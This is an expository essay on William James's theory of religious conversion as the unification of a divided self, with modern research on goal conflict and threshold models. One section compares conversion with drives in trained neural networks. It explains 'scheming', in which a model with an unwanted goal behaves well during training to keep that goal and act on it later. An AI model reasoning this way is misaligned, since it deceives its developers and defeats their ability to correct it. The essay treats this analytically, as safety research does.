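# Conversion as the unification of a divided self: William James's account, its tests, and the comparison with drives in trained neural networks

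## What James meant by conversion, and why it is compared with neural networks

In the psychology of religion, conversion is a lasting change in which religious beliefs and aims that had meant little to a person come to direct their life. The best-known psychological account is by the Harvard psychologist and philosopher William James (1917), in *The Varieties of Religious Experience*, a book of lectures he gave at Edinburgh in 1901 and 1902 and first published in 1902. James opens the ninth lecture by defining conversion as "the process, gradual or sudden, by which a self hitherto divided" and conscious of being wrong, inferior and unhappy becomes unified and conscious of being right, superior and happy, because it has gained a "firmer hold upon religious realities".

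In James's definition, conversion starts from a divided self, his term for a person with conflicting aims, which either take control in turn or pull in different directions at once. It ends when the aims no longer conflict and the person feels the difference. This can take anything from a moment to several years. Only the last clause of the definition, about religious realities, makes the process religious. A few pages later James expresses the same idea in terms of a "habitual centre of personal energy", the group of ideas to which a person is devoted and from which he or she acts. In a convert, religious ideas have moved from the edge of the mind to this centre.

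James takes no side on whether God brings the change about. In his first lecture, he separates the question of how a state of mind arose from the question of what it is worth. He thought religious people often confused the two, and he argues that no answer to the first settles the second. So he did not mean his psychological explanation of conversion to discredit it.

### Augustine's two wills

The classic case is Augustine, a fourth-century teacher of rhetoric who later became a bishop and a founder of Western theology. He was raised half pagan, half Christian at Carthage, moved to Rome and then Milan, joined the Manicheans (a sect that saw the world as a war between light and darkness), then left them and became a sceptic. All this time he wanted to live chastely but did not.

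In his *Confessions*, Augustine describes two wills, an old one strengthened by habit and a new one still too weak to overcome it, which "contended with each other and disturbed my soul". He writes that he was himself in both, though more so in the one he approved of. He was convinced that the new life was better, but the old one still pleased him and held him. He compares himself to a sleeper who means to get up and sinks back. He could only answer God's call with "Presently; yes, presently; wait a little while".

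Augustine's struggle ended in a garden in Milan in 386. He heard a voice telling him to take and read, opened the Bible at random, and found a verse against "chambering and wantonness", that is, sexual licence, which seemed to be addressed straight to him. The American psychologist James Leuba had studied the same scene in *A Study in the Psychology of Religious Phenomena* (1896), six years before the *Varieties* came out. He noticed that by the time Augustine was in the garden, the conflict had narrowed to one attachment, his love of his mistresses, whom he imagined plucking at his clothes and asking whether he would really send them away for ever. In Leuba's account, once this attachment gave way, so did all of Augustine's resistance, and he was glad to be rid of what he had dreaded losing.

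James reports in a footnote that Louis Gourdon, in a French essay of 1900, disputed the timing of Augustine's conversion in the *Confessions*. Gourdon studied what Augustine wrote just after the scene in the garden and concluded that the crisis ended Augustine's old way of life for good but took him to Neoplatonism, a spiritual philosophy descended from Plato. He came over fully to Christianity only about four years later. If Gourdon was right, the inner conflict ended well before the doctrine was in place, which fits a theory that puts unity first. But it also raises a doubt about James's reliance on personal accounts, because Augustine, his best witness, had run two events together in telling his own story.

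### The evidence James had to work with

Most of the systematic evidence came from Edwin Starbuck, who had begun his inquiry as a student at Harvard. In *The Psychology of Religion*, Starbuck (1901) reports that he sent out eleven printed questions, on topics from childhood temptations to relapses after conversion, and asked people to reply with an account of their own lives. He received 192 accounts of conversion complete enough to use, 120 from women and 72 from men. Nearly all the respondents were Protestants and most were American. Ministers and students were somewhat overrepresented because he could reach them more easily.

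In his 1899 preface to Starbuck's book, James admits that he had given the plan for the survey only faint praise. He thought people would repeat the stock phrases of their churches and that percentages drawn from such answers would mean little. He changed his mind after reading a large part of the raw material, and Starbuck later gave him the manuscripts to use in his lectures.

James was most impressed by the parallel Starbuck found between conversion and ordinary adolescence. Young people in evangelical families usually converted between fourteen and seventeen, after a period of brooding, anxiety and a sense of sin, and came out of it happy and more confident. Young people who never converted went through much the same thing at the same age. By Starbuck's figures, the religious version was far more intense and lasted about a fifth as long, so ordinary conversion looked like a compressed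 form of growing up.

Starbuck's questions were leading. Respondents read a list of possible answers (breaking pride, public confession, feeling God's forgiveness) before they described what the change consisted of, although Starbuck reports that few answered item by item. People with a warm interest in religion were also more willing to reply. A more serious problem is his test for including a case, which was only that the person believed the event to be "a real turning-point or the beginning of a new life". This excluded people who struggled for years and never reached a turning point, so the sample cannot show how often a divided self stays divided.

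James worried that converts' memories were shaped by what their church expected. Jonathan Edwards, the eighteenth-century revival preacher, had seen converts dwell on the parts of their experience that matched the expected steps until they forgot the rest. For this reason the *Varieties* mostly passes over the teenagers Starbuck studied in favour of unusual adults, who had less of a pattern to copy. James says he chose his examples from the more extreme expressions of the religious temperament, which gave him fresher testimony but meant he could not claim it was typical.

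Leuba also kept to sudden and well-marked cases, because he thought conversion was easier to see in violent changes than in slower ones. Many of his converts were drunkards. One of them was John B. Gough, who became a temperance speaker and whose reform Leuba describes without mentioning God or Christ. A stranger spoke kindly to Gough in the street, and Gough resolved to sign the temperance pledge for that man's sake. Leuba calls this practically the conversion of an atheist. He concluded that doctrine is secondary, and that conversion in the broadest sense is the reduction of a moral conflict within a person.

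James's neatest phrase for conversion is "reducing contending desires to one direction", which gives the core of his theory, though he did not offer it as a definition. He was describing a biological growth that he believed lay behind the "faith-state", his name for the peace and trust that follow when a person stops struggling.

James agreed with much of this but thought it too narrow. Leo Tolstoy, the Russian novelist, came close to suicide because life seemed meaningless to him, and guilt over a particular vice had little to do with it. He too recovered by changing what he lived for. James also had a different idea of unity. He thought the impulses of a growing character must end up as "a stable system of functions in right subordination". Such a system can contain many aims as long as they are ranked, whereas a person whose desires all run in one direction has, for practical purposes,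 only one.

### Once-born and twice-born

James took the terms "once-born" and "twice-born" from the English writer Francis W. Newman, who had used them to divide God's children into two groups. Once-born people have very little to unify, because their impulses agree with one another from the start, and their religion grows without a crisis. The Unitarian preacher Edward Everett Hale, for instance, wrote in answer to one of Starbuck's circulars that he had always known God loved him. He had no idea what the "problem of life" was that so many young men and women faced in the novels of his youth.

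Twice-born people have to give up one life before they can enter another. They cannot reach peace by adding up the good things in life and subtracting the bad. James traces this need to "a certain discordancy or heterogeneity" in the temperament they were born with, and his examples range from the comic to the desperate. The reformer Annie Besant would fight any opponent from a public platform, but at a hotel she would go without what she wanted rather than ring for the waiter. When the novelist Alphonse Daudet was fourteen, his brother died and his father cried out at the news. One part of Daudet wept while another noted how well the cry would go at the theatre.

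James mentions a theory that some people are built like this because they inherit clashing traits from incompatible ancestors, but he says it needs corroboration. He also warns that the two types are abstractions and that most people are mixtures. He goes on to claim that in everybody the normal development of character consists chiefly in "the straightening out and unifying of the inner self". On that view, a convert goes through an ordinary process in an extreme form.

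### Conversions away from religion, and to money

James writes that religious conversion is "only one species of a genus that contains other types as well". People can also be reborn out of religion into unbelief, or out of moral scruple into licence. Love, ambition, greed, revenge or patriotism can also bring about a rebirth. In every case he finds the same form of event, in which stability follows a period of turmoil and inconsistency.

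James's example of a conversion to unbelief, which Starbuck called "counter-conversion", is the French philosopher Théodore Jouffroy. Doubts had troubled Jouffroy for a long time. Pacing his room late one December night, he followed them to their end, even as he clung to his childhood, his family and his country. By morning none of his old belief was left. This settled the matter for good, yet he calls the days that followed "the saddest of my life".

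Jouffroy's case fits poorly with the definition that opens the ninth lecture, where the unified self is a happy one, because he gained stability but lost his happiness. If his case belongs to the same genus, as James says it does, then happiness cannot be common to the whole genus, and the shared feature must be stability.

The other case comes from an essay on decision of character by John Foster. A young man spent a large inheritance on two or three years of parties, and his friends dropped him when the money was gone. One day he went out meaning to kill himself and wandered to the top of a hill overlooking his former estates. He sat there for hours, resolved to get them all back, then jumped up and set off to earn whatever he could by the first means he found. He saw a heap of coal on the pavement in front of a house and offered to shovel it in. He took his few pence, asked for food and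 drink as well so that he wouldn't have to spend them, and went on to the next job. In time he had enough to trade in cattle. He more than recovered the estates and died a miser worth £60,000.

This story is weak evidence. Foster was passing it on secondhand, he says he had either never heard or forgotten part of it, and nobody recorded what the man was thinking on the hill. But it is an excellent illustration, because everything the man did afterwards, even cadging a meal, served a single purpose that was in no way religious.

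James used the same point against Ernest Murisier, whose 1901 French book on the disorders of religious feeling had made inner unification the mainspring of religious life. In note 207 of the *Varieties* James answers that "all strongly ideal interests, religious or irreligious, unify the mind" and tend to subordinate everything else to themselves. One therefore cannot judge whether a life is religious by its unity, and has to look at what the person believes and feels. James thought this content much more important than the form. He still found Murisier's book instructive, and his objection does not undermine the psychology of unification. It means that one can study how a mind becomes organised around an aim without first deciding whether the aim is good.

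### Neural networks, drives and scheming

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through many layers of simple arithmetic. The output depends on adjustable numbers called weights, of which a large language model has billions. Nobody sets these by hand. The weights start out more or less random, so the network's first outputs are poor. A training program scores the outputs by a measure the developers have chosen, then shifts each weight a little in the direction that would have improved the score. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

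Training first scores a language model on how well it predicts the next piece of a text. Later stages often use reinforcement learning, in which the program scores whole answers or finished tasks and strengthens whatever led to high scores. So developers choose the tasks and the scoring, but they do not directly choose what the network learns to do in order to score well. They can read only part of that from the weights afterwards.

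The network may learn a set of heuristic drives, which are learned tendencies to bring about some result in certain situations, without a plan that covers all situations. A model trained to write software might acquire a tendency to get failing tests to pass and another to produce answers that human raters like. Usually both tendencies favour the same behaviour, but they conflict when the quickest way to pass a test is a trick that any rater would object to. "Drive" here refers only to a tendency in behaviour, whether or not the network feels an urge.

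Consolidation is a hypothesised further change in which several such drives give way to one goal that governs behaviour generally. It matters mainly because of scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training so that it can pursue its own goal later. Suppose a model has a goal its developers would not want, and can tell when it is in training. If it acts on the goal openly, training will change its weights and may remove the goal, whereas behaving well preserves the goal until the model has a better chance to act on it.

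That reasoning only works for a model with a goal to protect, one that stays the same across situations and extends beyond the current task. A loose collection of drives, each tied to its own kind of situation, gives a model much less to plan for. Such a model can still do harm, but the harm would more likely appear in the situations where the responsible drive normally operates, and testers could hope to find it there. A model with a single goal might behave well in a test as a means to that goal. Much would depend on the goal, since a model that had consolidated around the aims its developers intended could be more dependable than one with a loose collection of drives.

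James's account of conversion is compared with neural networks because it describes how a person with several competing aims comes to be controlled by one, and because its terms apply to misers as well as saints.

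## How a self is divided among competing aims

In James's account, the ideas in an ordinary mind already fall into groups that have little to do with one another. He writes that each aim a person pursues brings its own kind of excitement and gathers the ideas that serve it. While one group holds the person's interest, the ideas that go with other aims may drop out of mind altogether.

James's example is a US president who goes camping. The worries of office fade, and people who knew only the politician would hardly recognise the camper. When the holiday ends, he changes back. If he stayed in the woods for good, James says, he would be a transformed man for all practical purposes. The only reason people do not call a holiday a transformation is that the reverse change follows so soon.

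James regards this alternation as the most complete form of division. In a less complete form, two or more groups of aims coexist, but only one leads to action and the rest remain wishes. The same President, back at his desk and proud of his office, might wonder whether it is all vanity and whether he would be better off as a woodcutter, but do nothing about it. Augustine's wish for a purer life was of this sort for years, though he suffered far more from it.

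The President is the most completely divided man in the lecture, yet he seems perfectly content. He avoids conflict by compartmentalising, letting different aims control his behaviour in different situations without unifying them. As long as the situations stay separate, he has no reason to change. James's unhappy people, by contrast, want one thing while doing another, or remember afterwards what they wanted before. So a person can be deeply divided without minding it, and a theory in which divided selves move towards unity has to include either distress at the division or something else that starts the change.

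### Besant, Alline and temperament

The inborn discord that James saw in twice-born people comes in degrees. He thought people are more divided the more intense and sensitive they are and the more different temptations they face, so division depends on circumstances as well as temperament.

Besant is one of James's mild cases. She debated fearlessly in public but would not ring for a waiter. As the young mistress of a house, she was afraid of her servants and let careless work pass. She would spend an unhappy quarter of an hour working up the courage to reprove someone, and she jeered at herself as a fraud. James counts this much inconsistency as "amiable weakness".

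Henry Alline, who became an evangelist in Nova Scotia, had a much worse time, although James notes that his sins were of the most harmless kind. Alline loved parties, but he did not get drunk or swear, and he kept up his prayers. After a party he would lie awake with guilt, promise never to go again and beg forgiveness for hours. Then he would hear the music, drink a glass of wine and give in.

The behavior described so far is alternation, but Alline also describes evenings when he pretended to be tired, asked the fiddler to stop, and went outside to walk, crying and praying. When he rejoined his friends, he would propose a merry song so that nobody would guess how he felt. He kept leading these parties for months after they had become a torment to him, partly to keep his friends' good opinion. Alline could go through both alternation and coexistence in a single night, so the terms describe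 moments better than types of people.

John Bunyan, the author of *The Pilgrim's Progress*, is further along the scale. Words urging him to sell Christ ran through his mind a hundred times in a row, and he kept answering that he would not. One day, out of breath, he gave in to the thought, and was in despair for more than a year.

James had no way to measure temperament apart from the conduct he meant it to explain. He could say that Alline was more divided than Besant, but not how much of the difference came from Alline's temperament and how much from a religious culture in which a party was "carnal mirth".

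### Putting numbers on conflict

To study division in people who had not written confessions, psychologists needed something they could count. The American psychologist Robert Emmons chose the personal striving, something a person is typically trying to do, such as "be considerate of others" or "remain as independent as possible as long as I can". *Gods and Goals* (Emmons, 2008) traces the idea to Floyd Allport, who suggested in 1937 that what people are trying to do might describe their personalities better than their traits. People never finish with a striving, and they may be doing very little about it. Strivings suit James's theory well because a record of what people did would miss the wishes that never lead to action.

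In *Conflict among Personal Strivings*, Emmons and King (1988) asked 88 undergraduates in two studies to list 15 strivings each. The students rated how much their strivings conflicted with one another and how ambivalent they felt about each one. Two strivings conflict to the degree that success in one harms progress in the other. Ambivalence means having mixed feelings about a single striving, such as both wanting to marry and dreading it.

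To measure conflict, the students filled in a matrix, judging for each pair of strivings whether success in one would help the other, harm it or make no difference. Here is an invented example for a student with three strivings, with each effect scored from −2 (very harmful) to +2 (very helpful).

| Success in this striving | Effect on marks | Effect on friendships | Effect on fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
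| Get top marks | – | −2 | −1 |
| See more of my friends | −1 | – | +2 |
| Keep fit | +1 | +1 | – |

The student has to rate each pair in both directions, because harm need not be mutual. Studying for top marks ruins her social life (−2), but seeing her friends takes up only a little of her study time (−1). Friends and fitness help each other because she and her friends play football together. Three strivings require 3 × 2 = 6 ratings, and 15 require 15 × 14 = 210.

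Adding up the whole matrix gives an overall score. In this example the harmful ratings (−4) and the helpful ones (+4) cancel to zero, which is also the score of a student whose strivings had no effect on one another. For this reason some later researchers measured only harm, or measured harm and help separately. In *Me Against Myself*, Riediger and Freund (2008) review the field and report that, when the two are measured separately, conflict between goals goes with lower well-being and mutual help has no relation to it. A single net score therefore mixes conflict, which matters for well-being, with help, which apparently does not.

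Emmons and King used daily diaries and experience sampling, in which researchers prompt people at intervals to report what they are feeling or doing. Students with more conflict and ambivalence had more negative moods, depression, neuroticism and psychosomatic complaints. Those with more conflict had also been ill more often over the past year and had visited the health centre more often. In his dissertation, *Personal Strivings*, Emmons had sampled students' moods and thoughts on 84 occasions over three weeks and found a similar link with negative moods. Pleasant moods were most closely associated with how much the students valued their strivings and how far they had fulfilled them in the past.

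In a third study, Emmons and King sampled undergraduates' thoughts and activities at random over three weeks. The students were less likely to act on strivings that involved conflict or ambivalence, but they spent more time thinking about them. This is close to James's coexistence, in which some aims take up a person's attention but never lead to action. The conflict may not have caused the inaction, though, since students may have judged a striving to be in conflict because they kept noticing that they were neglecting it.

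### What a conflict score leaves out

Gorges and Grund (2017), in *Aiming at a Moving Target*, reviewed 35 studies of conflict between personal goals and found that researchers were measuring different things. Some treat conflict as a structure, a relation between goals that holds whether or not the person is thinking about them. Others treat it as a process that occurs when a person is choosing, planning or acting. The matrix measures structure, while a researcher studying the process might ask people to recall a recent occasion when they felt torn between two activities.

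Gorges and Grund point out that people may have conflicting goals without being bothered by the conflict, as long as they do not try to pursue both at once. James's camping President is in this position. Goals that are compatible in general can also conflict on a particular occasion. Being a good friend does not rule out being good at one's job, but there may not be time for both on a given evening. Going to one friend's party and helping another move house can clash even though both serve friendship.

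This complicates any attempt to test James with a matrix. In one experiment that Gorges and Grund describe, people reported more conflict after the researchers led them to name more concrete goals. Even someone whose whole life served God would have to choose between praying and visiting the sick at four o'clock. A convert could therefore be fully unified in James's sense and still report plenty of conflict if asked about small enough goals.

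Most of this research concerns shortages of time, money or energy. Only five of the 35 studies explicitly dealt with inherent conflict, in which the goals themselves, or the ways of reaching them, are incompatible. A manager who wants to be friends with the staff but also has to judge their work has an inherent conflict, which more time would not resolve. James's main cases, including Augustine's, are inherent conflicts, so most of the modern evidence is about a milder and more practical problem than his.

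James's cases also contain much ambivalence. Augustine was afraid that God would cure him of lust too soon, and Alline dreaded the parties he organised. A matrix would record that Alline's parties harmed his religion but not that he had come to hate them. The distinction between ambivalence and goal conflict may also affect the results. Kelly, Mansell and Wood (2015), in *Goal Conflict and Well-being*, reviewed research on several kinds of inner division and judged the evidence of harm to be weakest for goal conflict and stronger for ambivalence.

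A person can behave differently in different roles without having conflicting goals. Someone may be strict at work and playful with the children and see no clash between the two. In *The Divided Self*, Donahue, Robins and colleagues (1993) studied self-concept differentiation, the tendency to see oneself as having different traits in different social roles. People rated how well a set of traits described them in each of five roles, and those whose ratings varied most scored highest. Besant, bold as a public speaker and timid at home, would have scored high, but the score does not measure whether a person's goals interfere with one another.

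Donahue and colleagues asked whether variation in how people see themselves across social roles is a useful specialisation or a sign of a fragmented self. Among college students and middle-aged women, those who varied more were more depressed and tended to reject social norms. *The divided self and psychological (mal) adjustment* (2013), a meta-analysis of 54 samples, supports the fragmentation view overall, but the link between variation and poor adjustment was stronger in more individualistic cultures. Where people expect to behave differently with parents, friends and superiors, variation may be a weaker sign of poor adjustment.

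Other research suggests that the variation itself may not be the main problem. In two studies of college students, Sheldon, Ryan and colleagues (1997) found that students' traits varied across roles along with how authentic they felt in each one. *The Divided Self Revisited* reports that, among both 133 students and 31 psychiatric inpatients, adjustment depended more on how clear an idea people had of who they were than on how much they varied across roles.

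### Does conflict push people towards unity?

If conflict between goals drives people towards unity, it should at least be unpleasant, and on average it is. Iszard (2021), in *The Role of Inter-goal Conflict in Depressive Symptomatology*, cites a 2017 meta-analysis of goal conflict and well-being by Gray, Ozer and Rosenthal as evidence that people with more conflict have more depression and negative mood and function less well. Iszard's own review, part of a doctoral thesis, covers ten studies of depression with a total of 1,437 participants.

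Most of these studies report a correlation, a number from −1 to 1, where 0 means two measures have no straight-line relation. The correlations between conflict and depression range from .10, in a group of 80 students, to .43, in a German study that compared depressed patients with other people. In Emmons and King's first study, with 40 students, the correlation was .34. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with the other. A correlation of .34 accounts for about 12% of the differences in depression, and one of .20, which is more typical of the ten studies, accounts for 4%.

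It is also unclear whether conflict or distress comes first, since depressed people may see conflict everywhere. Moberly and Dickson (2018), in *Goal Conflict, Ambivalence and Psychological Distress*, followed 210 undergraduates for a month. Students with more conflict were more depressed at the start, but their conflict did not predict any change in depression. Iszard's review includes another study, of 180 students, in which conflict weakly predicted later symptoms even after the researchers controlled for earlier ones. Emmons and King found that conflict predicted psychosomatic complaints over a year, but its correlation with depression a year later was only .19, too small to rule out chance in a group of 51. They had not measured depression at the start, so they could not tell whether it had changed.

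Donahue and colleagues have some evidence that at least some inner division may result from an unsettled life rather than cause it. Women who were poorly adjusted at 21 saw themselves as more divided across roles more than 30 years later. Frequent changes of job and relationship also predicted this kind of division nine years later.

The most direct evidence against a strong push towards unity is that conflict lasts. When Emmons and King followed up with their students after a year, the students' ratings of conflict and ambivalence were stable. A year is short compared with Augustine's struggle, and ratings can be stable even if everyone improves a little, as long as the most conflicted students remain the most conflicted. Still, if conflict regularly forced a resolution, the most conflicted students should have changed the most.

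Conflict among a person's aims shows more sign of changing over a lifetime. Riediger and Freund asked 81 adults to keep diaries on nine days and to note, for each activity, whether they wanted to be doing something else or felt that they should be. At some point, 98% of the younger adults (aged 20 to 35) and 90% of the older ones (aged 59 to 78) wanted to be doing something else. The feeling that they should be doing something else was much less common among the older adults (55%, against 88% of the younger). A second study, of people aged 20 to 70, also found less conflict with age. In both studies, people felt worse when they were in conflict, and older people's lower rate of conflict partly explained why they felt better.

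This fits James's claim that character normally develops by becoming more unified. But Riediger and Freund compared people of different ages rather than following the same people as they grew older. Their explanation is that older people pursue fewer goals, choose goals that resemble one another, and face fewer demands from other people. Most of the older diarists had retired, so their conflicts may have faded because competing demands went away, without any one aim becoming dominant.

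People sometimes respond to inner struggle by giving something up. *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes of goal adjustment* (Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues, 2025) combined 235 studies of how people change their goals. One predictor of dropping a goal was an "action crisis", in which obstacles pile up until a person starts to weigh going on against giving up (a correlation of .36, from seven results covering about 3,100 people). An action crisis is closer to ambivalence about one goal than to conflict between two, so this supports James only indirectly. Dropping a goal also falls well short of unifying the self, because a student who gives up one of 15 strivings still has 14, which may conflict as much as before.

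Other people seem to be satisfied with their lives despite having conflicting goals. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Does Goal Conflict Necessarily Undermine Wellbeing?*, surveyed 846 Chinese college students and found a correlation of only −.07 between goal conflict and life satisfaction. Students with more conflict were more likely to have mixed emotions, and those with mixed emotions were less satisfied. Once the researchers accounted for mixed emotions, conflict itself made no detectable difference. They measured everything at one time, so they cannot show that conflict came first. *Why are hedonists less happy than eudaimonists?* also reports no significant effect of goal conflict on life satisfaction.

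The evidence supports a weaker premise than James's theory seems to need. Conflict bothers many people and may make some of them readier to change, but it can also last a long time without being resolved. *The Take Control Course*, which sets out the reasoning behind a therapy group, treats conflict between goals as a normal part of life that can cause illness when it persists. Its example is an anxious mother who wants her daughter to do normal things but also wants to keep her safe, and is reluctant to let her leave the house. Plenty of parents with both aims manage by being flexible, letting the child go out and asking when she will be back, and they would not benefit from losing either aim.

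## How one aim takes over as the centre

People can live with conflicting aims for years, so the conflict alone can't explain why it sometimes ends. James looked for the explanation in emotional excitement. He writes that at any moment, part of what is in a person's mind is "hot". That part feels like "mine" and "here", and the person's wishes and decisions start from it. The rest is cold, and the person can think about it without wanting to act on it.

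James calls the ideas a person is devoted to and acts from the "hot place" in consciousness. In a divided self it keeps moving, sometimes very quickly. In a conversion it settles permanently in one system of ideas, which becomes the habitual centre of the person's energy. These ideas may be old ones, since James points out that someone can have the same thought many times before one day feeling its full meaning.

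James admits that psychology cannot explain why the change happened on that day. It can describe in general how such changes go, but neither an onlooker nor the convert can account for all the forces at work in a particular case. He considers saying that the idea has gained "motor efficacy", the power to make a person act, but dismisses this as a roundabout way of stating the same fact, because the source of that efficacy would still need explaining. He falls back on an image of balance, which he calls hackneyed.

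### The leaning wall

James pictured the mind as a system of ideas that strengthen or check one another. Experience adds some ideas and removes others, and a person's instincts change with age. James thought these small changes could weaken the whole system, like a building, while habit kept it standing. Then a new perception or an emotional shock brings it down, and the ideas settle into a more stable arrangement around a new centre, where they seem to lock.

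James quotes Tolstoy's story about a man called S., who still said his prayers at night. One evening his brother watched him finish and asked, "Do you still keep up that thing?" Neither said any more about it, but S. never prayed again, and thirty years later he still did not go to church. Tolstoy compares his brother's remark to a finger pushing a wall that was about to fall under its own weight.

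James says that old habits and associations slow such a collapse, and new information speeds it up. He considers strong emotions the most likely triggers, because love, guilt, fear, anger, hope or resolve can come on suddenly.

Sometimes one aim takes over without a visible trigger. James prints the account of a man who had been obsessed for two years with a flirtatious young woman. He was walking to work one morning, thinking about her as usual, when he found himself turning round and almost running back to his room. He burned her letters and a lock of her hair, crushed her photographs under his heel, and never spoke or wrote to her again. He wrote that it was as if some outside power had laid hold of him. In James's view, two levels of the man's personality had been so evenly balanced that neither could dominate for a long time, until that balance broke.

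### The many-sided solid

James gives a better image in a footnote, where a lever pries up one edge of a many-sided solid block lying on face A. If the lever stops while the block is only partly tilted, the block falls back onto A. If the block tilts so far that its centre of gravity passes beyond the edge of A, it falls onto face B and stays there without the lever. The lever stands for the emotions that favour a new life, and the weight pulling the block back stands for old habits and inhibitions.

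The block analogy explains relapse, which the falling wall analogy does not. Two people at the same revival meeting may be almost equally moved, yet one is back to normal within a week and the other changes for good, because only one of them passed the critical tilt. The block also stays where it falls after the lever is removed, so the analogy explains how a conversion can outlast the excitement that caused it.

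James warns that mechanical analogies give the imagination only "a certain delusive help", and says that nobody knows why the new emotion wins in one person and not in another. Because the block lies on one face at a time, it can represent a person in whom one aim has displaced another, but not someone who fits several aims together.

### The block as a formula

A formula makes it easier to see what the image implies. The one below is an illustration and is not James's own. Let x be a person's orientation, with negative values for a life centred on the old aim and positive values for one centred on the new aim. Let h be the push towards the new aim. Let a be the strength with which the two ways of life exclude each other, so that a high value makes it hard to rest anywhere in between. Then draw a landscape whose height at each point is

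V(x) = x⁴/4 − ax²/2 − hx

and suppose that the person's state moves downhill, slowly, until it comes to rest in a hollow. The hollows lie where the ground is level, which means that x³ − ax − h = 0.

With a = 1 and no push, the landscape has hollows at x = −1 (the old life) and x = +1 (the new one), with a ridge between them at 0. The table shows where a person comes to rest as the push grows and then stops. The last column shows the same for a = −1, when the landscape has only one hollow.

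| Push towards the new aim (h) | Resting place when a = 1 | Resting place when a = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 0.20 | −0.88 | 0.19 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 0.34 |
| 0.40 | +1.16 | 0.36 |
| 0 again | +1.00 | 0 |

When a = 1, a push of 0.38 moves the person only part of the way, and another 0.02 carries him across. The equation can be written as h = x³ − x, so the exact threshold is the largest value of x³ − x for negative x. That value is 2/(3√3), or about 0.385, at x = −1/√3, or about −0.58. At that push the old hollow and the ridge meet and disappear, so the state slides all the way to the new hollow and stays there when the push stops.

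If the push stops before the state has crossed the ridge, the state slides back to −1, which is James's relapse. A push only slightly above the threshold moves the state very slowly at first, so it also has to last. By this reasoning, one stirring sermon might have less effect than a week of them.

In the formula, removing the original push is not enough to undo the change, but a push in the opposite direction, stronger than −0.385, tips the person back. James therefore claimed too much when he called the fall onto the new face "an irreversible revolution". A lever could also pry the block off face B, and James's own cases include people who lost a settled faith.

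When a is zero or negative, there is no threshold, and orientation changes smoothly with the push. James's gradual conversions follow a similar course, but they last, whereas the person with a = −1 has gone back to where he started in the last row of the table. For a gradual change to last, the push would have to continue, perhaps because the person has built new habits that keep supplying it.

### Tests of threshold models

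Mathematicians call this landscape the cusp. It belongs to catastrophe theory, which studies how smoothly changing causes can produce sudden jumps, called "catastrophes" whether or not they are harmful. *A Cusp Catastrophe Model of Cult Conversions* (Downing, McGhee and O'Leary, 2005) applies it to people who join cults. Some converts describe a moment of "snapping", while others change so slowly that they cannot name a moment when it happened. The chapter compares sudden conversion to opening a stuck pickle jar, where the lid holds under increasing pressure until a tiny bit more makes it give way.

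Downing and colleagues drew on autobiographies and on reports by therapists and social scientists. This evidence can show that both kinds of conversion occur, but not that the sudden kind results from crossing a threshold. *Fitting the cusp catastrophe in R* (2009), which introduces software for testing cusp models against data, notes that most other applications of the cusp had also been qualitative.

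Van der Maas, Kolstein and van der Pligt (2003) tested the cusp more strictly on political attitudes. In *Sudden Transitions in Attitudes*, they fitted it to large data sets and found support for a model in which attitudes depend on information and involvement. Information corresponds roughly to h, and involvement (how much the issue matters to the person) corresponds roughly to a. They also found signs that involvement might be correlated with the attitude itself, which would be a problem because the model treats the two as separate. They called for better measures of both information and involvement.

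*Unfreezing attitudes* describes a later model with the same pattern. In this model, new information gradually shifts the opinions of people who are not very involved in an issue. Highly involved people hold one definite opinion or another, and need more information before they change. In the formula, doubling a from 1 to 2 likewise raises the threshold from 0.385 to about 1.09. The people who care most should therefore change their minds least often but most abruptly. James's most dramatic converts, for whom salvation was the most important thing in the world, fit this prediction well. But a political opinion matters much less than the centre of a person's life, so this is indirect evidence about conversion.

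A related idea might explain why the new arrangement lasts. *A Network Perspective on Attitude Strength* (Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues, 2017) treats an attitude as a network of beliefs, feelings and behaviour that cause one another. In this model, strong attitudes, which last and affect what people do, are the most densely connected networks. A convert who has joined a church, made friends there and begun to pray every day would have many such connections, and if one weakened, the others would help to restore it.

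A sudden change does not need a landscape with two hollows. Rigoli, in *The computations underlying religious conversion*, models conversion as a decision in which new information plays a part. If someone weighs the evidence for a religion and joins when belief seems the better choice, the evidence may build up slowly, but the decision to join can still come all at once. A person who simply weighs evidence should leave the religion at about the same level of evidence at which he joined, whereas in the cusp model he should stay until the evidence falls well below that level. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would have to follow people who convert and later leave.

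Jack Williams, in a thesis on religious conversion, reports that social scientists often find conversion to be a process lasting several years. He traces the popular picture of conversion as a single dramatic event partly to the *Varieties* and partly to a strain of North American Protestantism. James's definition allowed for gradual conversion, but he spent far more time on the sudden kind.

Modern writers on life-changing experiences have kept much of James's sequence. In *Defining Transformative Experiences*, Chirico, Pizzolante and colleagues (2022) review a neurobiological theory in which a long crisis prepares the change and acute stress triggers it, and a philosophical account in which a transformation can be the peak of many small changes. They report that most researchers regard the effects as long-lasting and irreversible. But if irreversibility is part of the definition, a person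 who relapses does not count as a case, so no study of such cases could find that the change wears off.

### Why trying can get in the way

Starbuck distinguished two types of conversion. In the volitional type, a person gradually builds new moral and spiritual habits. In the self-surrender type, the change is completed only after the person stops trying. James adopted the distinction but thought the two types were not very different. Even gradual converts have moments when progress speeds up, just as an athlete may suddenly grasp the finer points of a game after long practice. He also thought that in most cases, people who have done all they can by effort must leave the last step to something else.

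James explains self-surrender with the experience of trying to remember a name. Usually it helps to think of the places and people connected with it. Sometimes the name seems jammed, and trying harder makes things worse. If one gives up and thinks about something else, the name may turn up by itself half an hour later. James concludes that the effort started a hidden process, which continued after the effort stopped.

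Starbuck argued that effort blocks conversion because most people on the verge of it have a vivid sense of the sin they want to escape but only a vague idea of what they want to become. They therefore aim their efforts slightly wrong, and these efforts interfere with a new character that is already developing in them and differs from the one they imagine. He added that people who strain to improve themselves keep their attention on the imperfect self they are trying to leave.

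The case of David Brainerd, an eighteenth-century American missionary, shows both problems. While walking in a lonely place on a Friday morning in July 1739, he realised that all his fasting and praying had been for his own benefit, and that none of it obliged God to save him. On Sunday evening he walked there again and tried to pray, but he had no heart for it any more. His anxiety had gone too, and although he thought the Spirit of God had left him, he was not distressed. After about half an hour, "unspeakable glory" seemed to open to his soul, and he forgot about his own salvation.

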